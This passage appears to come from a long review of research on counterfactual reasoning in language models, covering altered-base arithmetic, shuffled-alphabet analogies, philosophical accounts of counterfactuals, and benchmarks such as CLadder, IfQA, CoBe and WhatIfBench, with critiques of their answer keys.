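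The arithmetic check tests whether a model can give the next number. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30. Half of the questions involve numbers like 28, which end in the highest digit, and the other half involve numbers ending in 0. A model that counted in base 10 would get only the second half right and score 50%. An early version of Claude scored 47.5% on this check in base 9, so it may never have been using base 9, and its addition score of about 1% is little evidence of whether it could add in that base. GPT-4 scored 90%, which makes this explanation much less likely for its errors.

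Passing the check does not guarantee that a model will apply the condition throughout the task. In the furniture task, a model had to give the new compass directions and the positions of three objects in the same answer. GPT-4 always gave the directions correctly. But when the compass was turned 180 degrees, it placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms, compared with 98 under the default directions.

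### Rewriting true premises

The logic task uses FOLIO, a set of problems in everyday English about whether a conclusion must be true, must be false or could be either, given some premises. Most of the premises agree with common sense. From 1,204 problems, Wu and colleagues chose the 81 for which GPT-4 rated every premise true and its rating of the conclusion's real-world truth matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have answered the original versions of all 81 correctly without reasoning from the premises.

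One researcher then rewrote the premises by hand to violate common sense, and another checked the results. In the paper's invented example, all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, and the model must decide whether all corgis are plants. The instructions tell the model to use no other common sense or world knowledge. In the comprehension check, the model sees the same premises and must choose which statement is definitely true, "All corgis are reptiles" or "All corgis are mammals."

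GPT-4 got 80 of the 81 original problems right and 67 of the rewritten ones. This gap is probably wider than it would be on a random sample of FOLIO, because the test used only originals on which GPT-4's beliefs supported the right answer. As with Joishy and colleagues' syllogisms, true premises may also have raised the score on the originals.

The design could also make the gap too small. Suppose a rewritten problem replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout. A model could change the word back, solve the sensible problem about dogs, and then put "headphones" in the answer. Wu and colleagues could not find a good way to prevent this and suggest it may explain why scores on the rewritten problems were fairly high.

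### Is the changed version just harder?

The main objection to these comparisons is that the changed task may be harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer than in base 10. Wu and colleagues also filtered out base-9 problems whose answers would have the same digits in base 10, which removed every sum that needs no carrying. If they drew the base-10 sums evenly from all pairs of two-digit numbers, about a quarter needed no carrying. This difference cannot explain much of GPT-4's 60-point drop, though, because GPT-4 got more than 98% of the base-10 sums right, including nearly all of those with carrying.

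A model's method can also make the task longer. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the sum back. The changed task then contains the whole default task plus two conversions, each of which can go wrong. Reasoning models sometimes work this way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses Wu and colleagues' addition prompt, includes sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. One adds the columns directly, and another converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146.

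Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the two versions equally difficult, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But they argue that needing extra steps is itself informative. For example, one of their tasks asks for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician who must first recall the tune in C major and then shift each note has more work to do than one who remembers the tune as a pattern of intervals. The extra work comes from having learned the tune in one key. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people could adapt to the changed tasks given enough time, but they did not test any people.

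GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 but only 38.6% in base 9. If difficulty came mainly from the number of digits, base 16 should have been harder, since it has 16 digits and base 9 has nine. Programmers often use base 16, so GPT-4 had probably seen far more of it than of base 9.

In the furniture task, GPT-4 scored 9% with the compass reversed, below the 17% expected from random placement, so its mistakes were probably systematic. PaLM-2, a Google model that was generally weaker in the study, scored 91% on the same rooms with the compass reversed and 84% with the default compass, so the reversed version cannot have been very hard in itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have learned different conventions from different training data.

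Worked examples also helped. After seeing 16 solved additions, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, which reduced the gap from about 60 points to 11.5. In base 8 the gap disappeared. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained in base 9, but the improvement also shows that GPT-4 was able to do most of these sums and often failed to use that ability without examples.

A model can score well on the default task without having memorized the answers. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit additions right in base 10, and there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for it to have seen most of the sums. It must have had some procedure for adding, but that procedure worked much less well in base 9, where it scored 14.6%, and in base 16, where it scored 9.1%. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and note that models with better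 default scores usually did better on the changed tasks too.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The same questions about difficulty led to a long dispute over letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than college students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

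Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be relying on similar material in its training data. They tested it with a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s, because s comes after c. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer p d i d. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most types of puzzle with the new alphabet.

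*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compares 263 people with three GPT models more systematically, using the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and short "alphabets" made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar and did especially badly with symbols.

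This comparison partly answers the difficulty objection because it includes the human data that Wu and colleagues lacked. If shuffling the alphabet made the simple puzzles much harder for everyone, people's scores should have fallen too. The contrast between people and GPT-3 was smaller on more complex puzzles, such as those that also reversed the letter order. With one such complication, people scored 36% and GPT-3 scored 33%.

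### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed that the models could make the analogies but had trouble finding positions in an unfamiliar list. To recognize that the last letter has moved two places forward, a solver has to know where both letters are. When Webb et al. asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, using distances of at most two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had guessed randomly among the possible distances.

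They then gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up each letter's position. In the example above, b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9 and b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10. GPT-4 could then identify that the last number had gone up by one, turn p d i c into 21 22 23 24, and change the 24 to 25, the position of s.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it ran code, but scored 21.7% without the tool. The version with the tool scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code rather than from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

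The 2024 preprint of the paper breaks down the errors by puzzle type. GPT-4 with code made only one error in 20 puzzles that moved the last letter forward, but it failed all 20 that required replacing an out-of-order letter. When it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it failed nine times out of ten. In those cases it did not use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed it was one letter. This supports the idea that finding positions was an obstacle.

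In 16 of the 20 failures on out-of-order letters, by contrast, GPT-4 had found another rule that also fit the example. Suppose x y l a w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to restore the alphabetical order, but "replace the fourth letter with k" fits just as well. The answer key accepts only answers that follow the intended rule. People often gave answers based on other rules too, so a wrong answer on these puzzles does not necessarily mean the solver failed to find an analogy.

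Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. A solver does not need to know that c is the 24th letter to see that s comes next. They had also checked that the models could find the letter before or after another in their altered alphabets, and GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time. They also argued that turning the letters into numbers defeats the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to involve no arithmetic.

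The two sides' checks measure different abilities. Lewis and Mitchell told the model to name the next letter, but in a puzzle the model has to find the relation itself. It must notice that n comes right after t before it can apply the same relation to c. Webb and colleagues' question about distances is closer to that first step. GPT-4 could therefore pass the check on neighboring letters and still fail to recognize the relation in the example.

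Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is harder to explain by trouble with counting. They used grids of digits in which the solver works out a missing entry from patterns in the rows and columns. GPT-4 scored 81% when the missing entry was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, and 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. The task involved no alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a comprehension check. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, so GPT-4 seems to have relied more on the usual position of the gap than on the familiar digits.

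Lewis and Mitchell's results support the conclusion that these models relied on familiar formats in a way that people did not, but they do not show which step failed. The code experiment shows that GPT-4 could often find and apply the right rule once it had the positions. But the code also converted the unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, much like converting base 7 to base 10, so the experiment is not good evidence that GPT-4 could reason directly in the new alphabet. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the code made the puzzles more familiar, but point out that people also solve problems this way and that GPT-4 came up with the conversion itself.

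### What newer models can do

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test to five newer models. Each model attempted 600 puzzles based on neighboring letters and 600 based on letters two places apart. The researchers do not mention giving the models a code tool.

| Model | Neighboring letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
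|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

In Webb and colleagues' study, people averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with letters two places apart, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so their results do not show the exact gap between the default and changed versions. But a default score cannot exceed 100%, so GPT-5.4's gap can be at most about one point on the first set and three on the second. For GLM-5.3, the limits are 41 and 70 points, which are too high to show whether its low scores come from the unfamiliar alphabet or from a general weakness at this kind of puzzle.

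Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguity. Qwen3.8-27B got 62.7% of the puzzles right across all six types, but only 3% of those with an out-of-order letter when letters were two places apart. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the answer key, so any answers based on another reasonable rule were marked wrong. The total score can also overstate how well a model uses the new order, because one of the six types asks the solver to delete a repeated letter, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet. A model that ignored the new order could still get all of these right and score about 17% overall.

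GPT-5.4's high score may also reflect exposure to the puzzles during training rather than better reasoning. Long and colleagues used only the shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, and the puzzles have been online since then. To address this concern for GPT-4, Webb and colleagues tested it with code on a second, newly shuffled alphabet, and it did about equally well. The other four models may also have seen the original alphabet and still did worse than GPT-5.4, so exposure alone does not ensure a high score. Testing on a new alphabet would be an easy way to rule out exposure as the explanation.

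Reasoning models have also narrowed the gap on false premises. The two that Joishy and colleagues tested showed almost no gap on syllogisms, but those syllogisms are simpler than FOLIO's problems, so the gap may remain on Wu and colleagues' rewritten problems.

For arithmetic, a useful retest would compare the bases on equally long problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a suitable design. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models add and multiply numbers of one to ten digits in both base 7 and base 10. The base-7 addition prompt states the rule for carrying, so a model does not have to remember it. Each model attempts every problem 32 times, which helps distinguish occasional slips from consistent errors. Answers must be in the right base. For 5 + 6 in base 7, the correct answer is 14, and a model that replies "11" gets no credit, even though that is the correct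 sum in base 10.

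## What else changes when a premise is changed

Telling a model to add in base 9 changes how it should write numbers and very little else. It is harder to limit what a supposition about the everyday world changes. If cats were vegetarian, they would presumably not eat fish, and shops would sell different cat food. Cats would still have whiskers. The supposition does not settle whether they would still have sharp teeth or chase mice, so anyone who writes an answer key has to decide which facts to keep.

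### Which facts can stay

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this difficulty in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). Suppose that nobody struck a dry match. Most people would agree that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. They imagine the match being struck and keep other facts the same, such as that it was dry and surrounded by oxygen. But the match did not light, and someone who instead kept that fact and the oxygen could conclude that the match would have been wet.

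Goodman called a fact "cotenable" with a supposition if the two can be kept together. If we suppose that the match was struck, we can keep the fact that it was dry but not the fact that it failed to light. But Goodman could not define the term without circularity. We can keep the dryness because the match would still have been dry if struck, which is another claim about what would have happened.

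Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) approached the problem by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, a statement about what vegetarian cats would do is true if they do it in the worlds most similar to ours in which cats are vegetarian. Cats keep their whiskers in those worlds because removing them would be an unnecessary further change. The approach is less helpful for deciding whether cats would keep their sharp teeth. Keeping them would break the usual link between teeth and diet, so the answer depends on whether preserving the teeth or preserving the link matters more when judging similarity.

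Sometimes two worlds seem equally close. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? Both could have been Italian, or both French. On Lewis's theory, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, because he is French in some of the closest worlds. On Stalnaker's theory, which uses a single closest world, the claim is neither true nor false if nothing determines which world that is. A benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't score this question well.

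### Two tasks with one name

Researchers use "counterfactual reasoning" for two tasks. The first is to deduce what follows from stated premises while ignoring anything else one knows about the subject. Joishy and colleagues use the term this way when they test whether models can follow premises that contradict established facts. The second is to answer a "what if" question, which requires keeping most of what one knows.

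The same question can have different correct answers in counterfactual reasoning and in deduction from stated premises. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The answer to this "what if" question is Italy, and to reach it a model has to give up its knowledge that Paris is in France but keep its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. If the instruction is to use only the stated premise, the correct answer is "cannot be determined", because the premise does not mention the tower.

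Even the answer "Italy" depends on which other facts we keep. It is the natural answer if someone redraws the border today. But if Paris had always been Italian, the French might have built the Eiffel Tower somewhere else, since they built it for an exhibition marking the centenary of the French Revolution.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether 6 is divisible by 2, supposing that 6 is prime. By the definition of a prime, the answer is no. But someone who treats this as a "what if" question might keep the fact that 6 is 2 × 3 and answer yes. If 6 is prime, that fact and the definition cannot both hold. Comparing possible worlds does not settle which answer is right, because there is no possible world in which 6 is prime. Lewis's theory counts every statement about what would follow from an impossible supposition as true, so it would accept both answers.

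### Deriving the answer from stated premises

For the deduction task, test designers can count a conclusion as correct only if the premises formally entail it. Once they have settled what the sentences mean, a program can compute the answer key without relying on anyone's beliefs about the world.

This method does not extend to "what if" questions. Adding "cats are vegetarian" to everything known about cats produces a contradiction, because cats are known to eat meat. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so it would follow both that vegetarian cats have whiskers and that they do not. Someone has to remove some facts first, and the rules of logic do not determine which ones. Leaving out all the background facts and adopting the closed-world assumption would give every question an answer, but the answer to whether vegetarian cats have whiskers would be no.

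### Computing the answer from a causal model

A causal model specifies what depends on what, and therefore which facts a change affects. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses such models to pose about 10,000 questions, each based on a small diagram of causes and effects among yes-or-no variables. A program computes the correct answer, and the designers then turn the problem into ordinary English. The questions cover three levels of reasoning distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

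In an invented example of an intervention, a hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild cases of a disease, and doctors give a treatment mainly to the severe cases.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the treatment | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery rate with the treatment | 50% | 90% |
| Recovery rate without it | 30% | 70% |

Four-fifths of the treated patients are severe cases, so their overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Among untreated patients, the rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%. The treated patients recover less often overall, although the treatment helps both severe and less severe cases.

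To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, we have to decide what else would change. In the causal model, severity influences treatment, but treatment does not influence how severe a case was to begin with. So half of the cases are still severe, and the recovery rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If the hospital treated no one, the rate would be 50%. In symbols,

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(recovery | treatment, *s*) × P(*s*),

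where *s* is the severity and "do" marks something that a person sets by intervening instead of merely observing.

The causal model thus answers Goodman's problem by keeping everything that is not an effect of the change. But someone has to supply the model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder's prompts as giving the causal structure and the probabilities. This makes the answer key exact, but it also makes the task much like deduction from stated premises. For vegetarian cats, there is no agreed model. Eating meat helped shape cats' teeth over millions of years, but changing a cat's diet today would not reshape its teeth, so whether the teeth are an effect of the diet depends on when the change takes place.

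Models have become much better at formal questions of this kind. On *CounterBench* (2025), a set of about 1,200 questions, most of the models originally tested scored about 50%, about the same as guessing. Wang, Du and colleagues (*The Illusion of What If*, 2026) tested six newer models on the same benchmark, and they scored between 77% and 86%.

### Applying rules to a knowledge graph

Writing a causal model for every question takes work, so Zellinger, Stephan and Roth (2024), in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, generated answers from general rules instead. They started with facts from Wikidata and rules that a program had extracted from regularities in those facts, such as the rule that citizens of a country tend to speak its language. They then added a false fact and applied the rules. For example, if Elvis Presley were a citizen of Denmark, he would speak Danish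 and still be a musician.

This method can produce thousands of questions about specific people and places, but the rules do not always match human judgment. Four to six people judged each of 306 new facts produced by the rules, and the majority agreed with only 58.2% of them. The majority considered about a fifth unlikely, and the rest were ties or had too little information. But people agreed that 99.7% of the facts unrelated to the supposition would stay the same.

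A pattern that holds among real facts may not hold under a supposition. Meg and Jack White played together in the White Stripes. Zellinger and colleagues mention the question of whether, if Meg were in Girls Aloud, Jack would be too, and point out that the answer might be different for a band that is not a girl group.

The rules also add facts without removing any. If Paris were the capital of Japan, a rule could place it in Asia, but no rule would remove the facts that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is Japan's capital. Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they had no simple way to generate such removals reliably.

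They created the questions mainly to test COULDD, a method for updating numerical representations of a knowledge graph when someone adds a supposition. They also tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was better than COULDD at recognizing changes but often rejected facts that should have stayed true. One question supposed that the boxer Joe Frazier had died in Moscow and asked whether the rapper E-40 would still be an actor, as he is in reality. ChatGPT answered that this was unlikely because the context provided no specific information about E-40's occupation, so it seems to have treated a "what if" question as an exercise in deduction.

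### Asking people

The remaining method is to ask people what would happen. Frohberg and Binder did this for CRASS, a 2022 multiple-choice benchmark with human-validated answers. Fixed options reduce disagreement, because people only have to agree on which option is best. But a model can also find the best option by eliminating the implausible ones.

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 3,800 questions without answer options. The 188 people who wrote the questions based them on Wikipedia passages and supplied the answers. A second person checked each answer, and if the two disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. One question is which mountain would be the highest if movement of the earth's crust lowered Mount Everest by 300 meters. Everest would then be 8,548 meters high, so the answer is K2, at 8,611. This assumes that the movement does not also lower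 K2, which most people would accept without thinking.

Other answers are less secure. One question is which team LeBron James would have played for in the 2018–2019 season if he had not been traded to the Los Angeles Lakers. The listed answer is his previous team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. But according to the passage, James had opted out of his contract with Cleveland and become a free agent, so he could have signed with any team. Yu and colleagues allowed more than one answer for 11.2% of the questions, but not for this one.

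Another question supposes that the video game *Elmo's ABCs* came out in North America at the same time as in Europe, and asks for the year of the European release. It actually came out in 1999 in North America and 2001 in Europe. Yu and colleagues count 1999 as correct and attribute one system's answer of 2001 to insufficient reasoning. But either date could be changed to match the other, as could either composer's nationality. The wording arguably suggests changing the North American date, which would make 2001 correct.

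The best system in the original tests, a version of GPT-3 with a search tool, matched an accepted answer about 47% of the time. Wang and colleagues' six models matched one 90% to 93% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from exposure to the questions, which have been public since 2023. In any case, matching the answer key on the question about James shows that a model can predict what people would say, which is different from working out what would have happened.

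Lin and colleagues check whether a model's answers are consistent, so they don't need an answer key. The model answers a question, then a changed version of it, and then a version that reverses the change. The first and third answers should match. But they would also match if the model ignored the change, so consistency alone does not show that the second answer was right.

### Early models and word cues

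Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied how language models responded to suppositions such as "If cats were vegetarians". The five models they tested in 2022 are long out of date. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish" as continuations of a sentence about feeding cats, rather than asking it questions. Having only two options avoids most disputes about the correct answer, since cabbages need only be a better choice than fish.

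The researchers adapted 128 items from a psychology experiment and generated 10,720 more. The table gives the percentage of generated items on which each model preferred the continuation (such as "cabbages") that fits the supposition.

| Model | After "If cats were vegetarians" | After "Because cats are carnivores" | After "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
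| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 39.4 |

High numbers are correct only in the first column. All five models chose "cabbages" more often after the supposition than after the true statement, so the supposition at least partly overrode their knowledge of cats. When the next sentence began with "In reality", the models should have gone back to "fish", but only GPT-3 changed its preference much. The others seem to have preferred "cabbages" largely because "vegetarians" appeared nearby. This affected GPT-3 too, since its preference for "cabbages" on the smaller set fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

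In a further test, Li and colleagues replaced "cats" with "pets", so that the models had no firm knowledge about what the animals ate. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so a following sentence about what people in fact feed them should end with "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end with "cabbages". On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 47.6% of the time after the "if" sentence and 32.2% after the "because" sentence, compared with 73.8% when there was no introductory sentence. It was therefore somewhat sensitive to the grammar, but the word "vegetarians" made it more likely to choose "cabbages" even when the sentence implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

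Li and colleagues also found that models were better at overriding a fact when they started with a stronger preference for the true answer. The researchers suggest that well-known facts may have appeared more often in the training data, including in sentences that suppose the opposite.

### Combining a premise with stored knowledge

Choosing "cabbages" after "vegetarians" requires only one association, but the question about the Eiffel Tower requires a model to replace one stored fact and then use another. Yamin and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes, in which the prompt supplied one causal link and the model had to supply the next. The table gives approximate scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extra training. Guessing would score 50%.

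| Relation of the supplied link to stored knowledge | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | If excessive rain causes flooding, does it damage infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| Adds to it | If excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts it | If excessive rain causes deserts to expand, does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
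| Is irrelevant to the question | If fatty food causes heart attacks, does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added information, but made little difference when the premise contradicted the model's world knowledge.

Some of the failures may be due to ambiguous questions. A language model generated the chains of events, and the intended reasoning in the cactus example is that more desert means more cacti. But someone who still assumes that too much water kills cacti could reasonably answer no. The models also had to say whether one event would "logically cause" another, so it is unclear whether the task is deduction or a "what if" question. Yamin and colleagues did not report how people answered, so it is hard to tell how much of the near-chance accuracy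 comes from ambiguity.

Their other experiment avoids this problem. They trained small networks from scratch on invented facts, so that every question had a definite answer. The networks first learned to combine two stored facts. Yamin and colleagues then trained them further on questions with a changed fact, which were of three types. These real-world examples have the same structure:

- **The change affects the first step:** if Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
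- **The change affects the second step:** if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?
- **The change is irrelevant:** if New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

The networks quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the last thing named in the premise. This gives the correct answer, "Italy", for the second example, but the wrong answer, "Canada", for the third. They never became good at questions with irrelevant changes, although these made up a third of the further training. The same networks easily learned a new answer format that involved no conflicting facts, so the problem was not simply that further training erased old knowledge.

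Including changed facts from the start of training worked much better, and accuracy approached 100% even on the worst type of question. So a network of this kind can learn when to keep a stored fact and when to replace it. The commercial models had the opposite weakness to the small networks. They handled irrelevant premises well but contradictory ones badly. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to commercial models being trained to be factually accurate, but they did not test that explanation.

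### CoBe

A yes-or-no question covers only one consequence of a change. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues present a benchmark of 2,377 short scenarios in which models must rewrite a whole passage after one event changes. The paper gives no publication date, but it cites model documentation consulted in April 2026.

Their answer key follows Pearl's approach to causal models. In their opening example, Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy, probably acting alone. To work out what would have happened if Oswald had not shot him, we first infer the background from what happened, including that no one else fired. We then remove Oswald's shot and keep that background fixed, so Kennedy lives. This differs from learning that Kennedy died and that Oswald did not shoot him, which would imply that someone else did.

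Each scenario comes with a list of what should change and what should stay the same. In one, a woman named Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 a.m., facing the sun, with Manhattan behind her. If she walks at 6 p.m. instead, Manhattan should still be behind her, but the sun should now be behind her too. A small Llama model's answer had her facing the setting sun, and one such mistake is enough to fail the item.

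GPT-5.4-Pro scored 55.70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.71% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.42%, for an average of 53.94%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller model, was close behind at 48.48%. The most common mistake was changing events that were not effects of the altered one. For example, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to an observatory. This time he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played the music, Gemini answered that the sky would have been clear.

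That is clearly an error, but whether some of the other answers count as failures depends on how one reads the request. In one passage, steel with a very high carbon content becomes brittle and breaks. Asked to rewrite the passage as if the steel had not broken, Claude lowered the carbon content. In the answer key, the steel is still brittle but doesn't break. This follows Pearl's rule, since the carbon content is a cause of the break, not an effect. But an ordinary editor might well do what Claude did, because a story in which brittle steel doesn't break needs an explanation.

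In another passage, someone going to a morning ceremony at a temple hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4-Pro had to change the text so that there was plenty of parking all morning, and it made the person leave later. The answer was marked wrong because, in the answer key, only the ceremony's timing causes the early start. Many readers would assume that the person also left early because of the parking.

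Raghavan and colleagues worded each request in three ways and found little difference in the scores, which they take as evidence that models did not misunderstand the task. But none of the wordings includes an instruction to leave earlier events unchanged, so all three allow the same misreading. The researchers left out such instructions on purpose, to see how models handle everyday requests. Adding one would show how many errors come from a different interpretation and how many from poor causal reasoning.

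### Questions with no single answer

Some suppositions are so broad that no list of consequences could serve as an answer key. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench from 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They collected candidate questions from websites such as Quora and an alternate-history forum, and kept about a third of them.

Since many explanations could be good, Wang and colleagues score each one in two ways. First, GPT-5.4 breaks the explanation into claims and checks whether the explanation explicitly supports each causal link between them. Then it grades the explanation from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and expresses uncertainty. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the two.

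GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The lowest score was 51.99. These are not percentages of correct answers. The check on causal links does not establish whether a link is true, so a false but clearly explained chain of events could do well on that half of the score. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the ranking stayed the same and scores changed by an average of 0.63 points. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

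Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a gap in the causal explanation. GPT-5.5 drifted away from the supposition in 14.5% of its weak answers, and the other models did so in 30% to 39% of theirs.

The grading criteria also depend on an assumption about what else may change. One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in World War II. A model described the likely effects on the war and on women's rights afterward, but received 3 out of 10 on one criterion because it did not explain what earlier change in American society would have made such pilots possible. Under CoBe's rules, a model would lose credit for inventing earlier changes of that kind. A model that handles the past in the way one benchmark rewards can therefore do badly on the other.

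## How stored knowledge leads models to wrong answers

Stored knowledge can mislead a model at several points in answering a question, even when the question has a definite answer. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, studied this with QASC, a set of elementary science questions that each combine two facts. One question supplies the facts that all cnidarians are aquatic and that cnidarians include jellyfish and anemones, then asks the model to pick the aquatic animal from eight options. The answer is jellyfish. Zhang created conflicts with stored knowledge by replacing the right answer in the facts with one of the wrong options. If the facts state that cnidarians include arachnids, the correct choice becomes "arachnids".

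A model could go wrong on the altered question in at least four ways. The responses in this table are invented.

| Where the error occurs | What a model might write |
|---|---|
| Reading the premise | The facts state that cnidarians include jellyfish, so the answer is jellyfish. |
| An intermediate step | All cnidarians are aquatic. Jellyfish are cnidarians, so the answer is jellyfish. |
| The final answer | Arachnids are cnidarians, so arachnids are aquatic. The answer is jellyfish. |
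| Accepting the premise | Arachnids are not cnidarians, so the supplied fact is wrong. |

Stored knowledge can interfere when a model reads a premise, works through an intermediate step or gives its final answer. One language model misread the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as meaning that no humans are made of glass. Zhang's model, described below, brought in real facts at an intermediate step. When a contest question redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, some models went straight to the final answer "3". Joishy and colleagues report that models occasionally dispute a premise in the middle of an explanation, in the form "Although the premises state X, we know Y".

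The first three errors all end in "jellyfish", so the answer alone does not show which one occurred. Written reasoning helps, but it can be hard to interpret. Joishy and colleagues quote the small DeepSeek model's reasoning on the CounterLogic question about cars and aircraft. The model treated facts about aircraft as irrelevant to cars, so it did not conclude that some cars are not vehicles. When "cars" and "vehicles" were swapped, it made a similar mistake at first, calling the correct inference a fallacy, but then concluded that not all vehicles are cars. It reasoned poorly both times but recovered only when the correct conclusion was also true in the real world.

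### Early measurements

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found a simple way to count such reversions. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type, such as one author with another, and checked whether a model gave the original answer or the substitute. Their memorization ratio is

M = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>),

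where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p<sub>s</sub> the share on which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original 30% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The ratio ignores the other 20% of its answers, which match neither. The models of the time often gave the original answer although the passage contradicted it, and larger models tended to do so more.

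The question about π comes from the "redefine" task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models were more likely to use the usual meaning of a redefined symbol. The task requires almost no reasoning, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the errors. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) reported a similar decline with size in *Pitfalls of Scale* when they assigned new values to physical constants and units.

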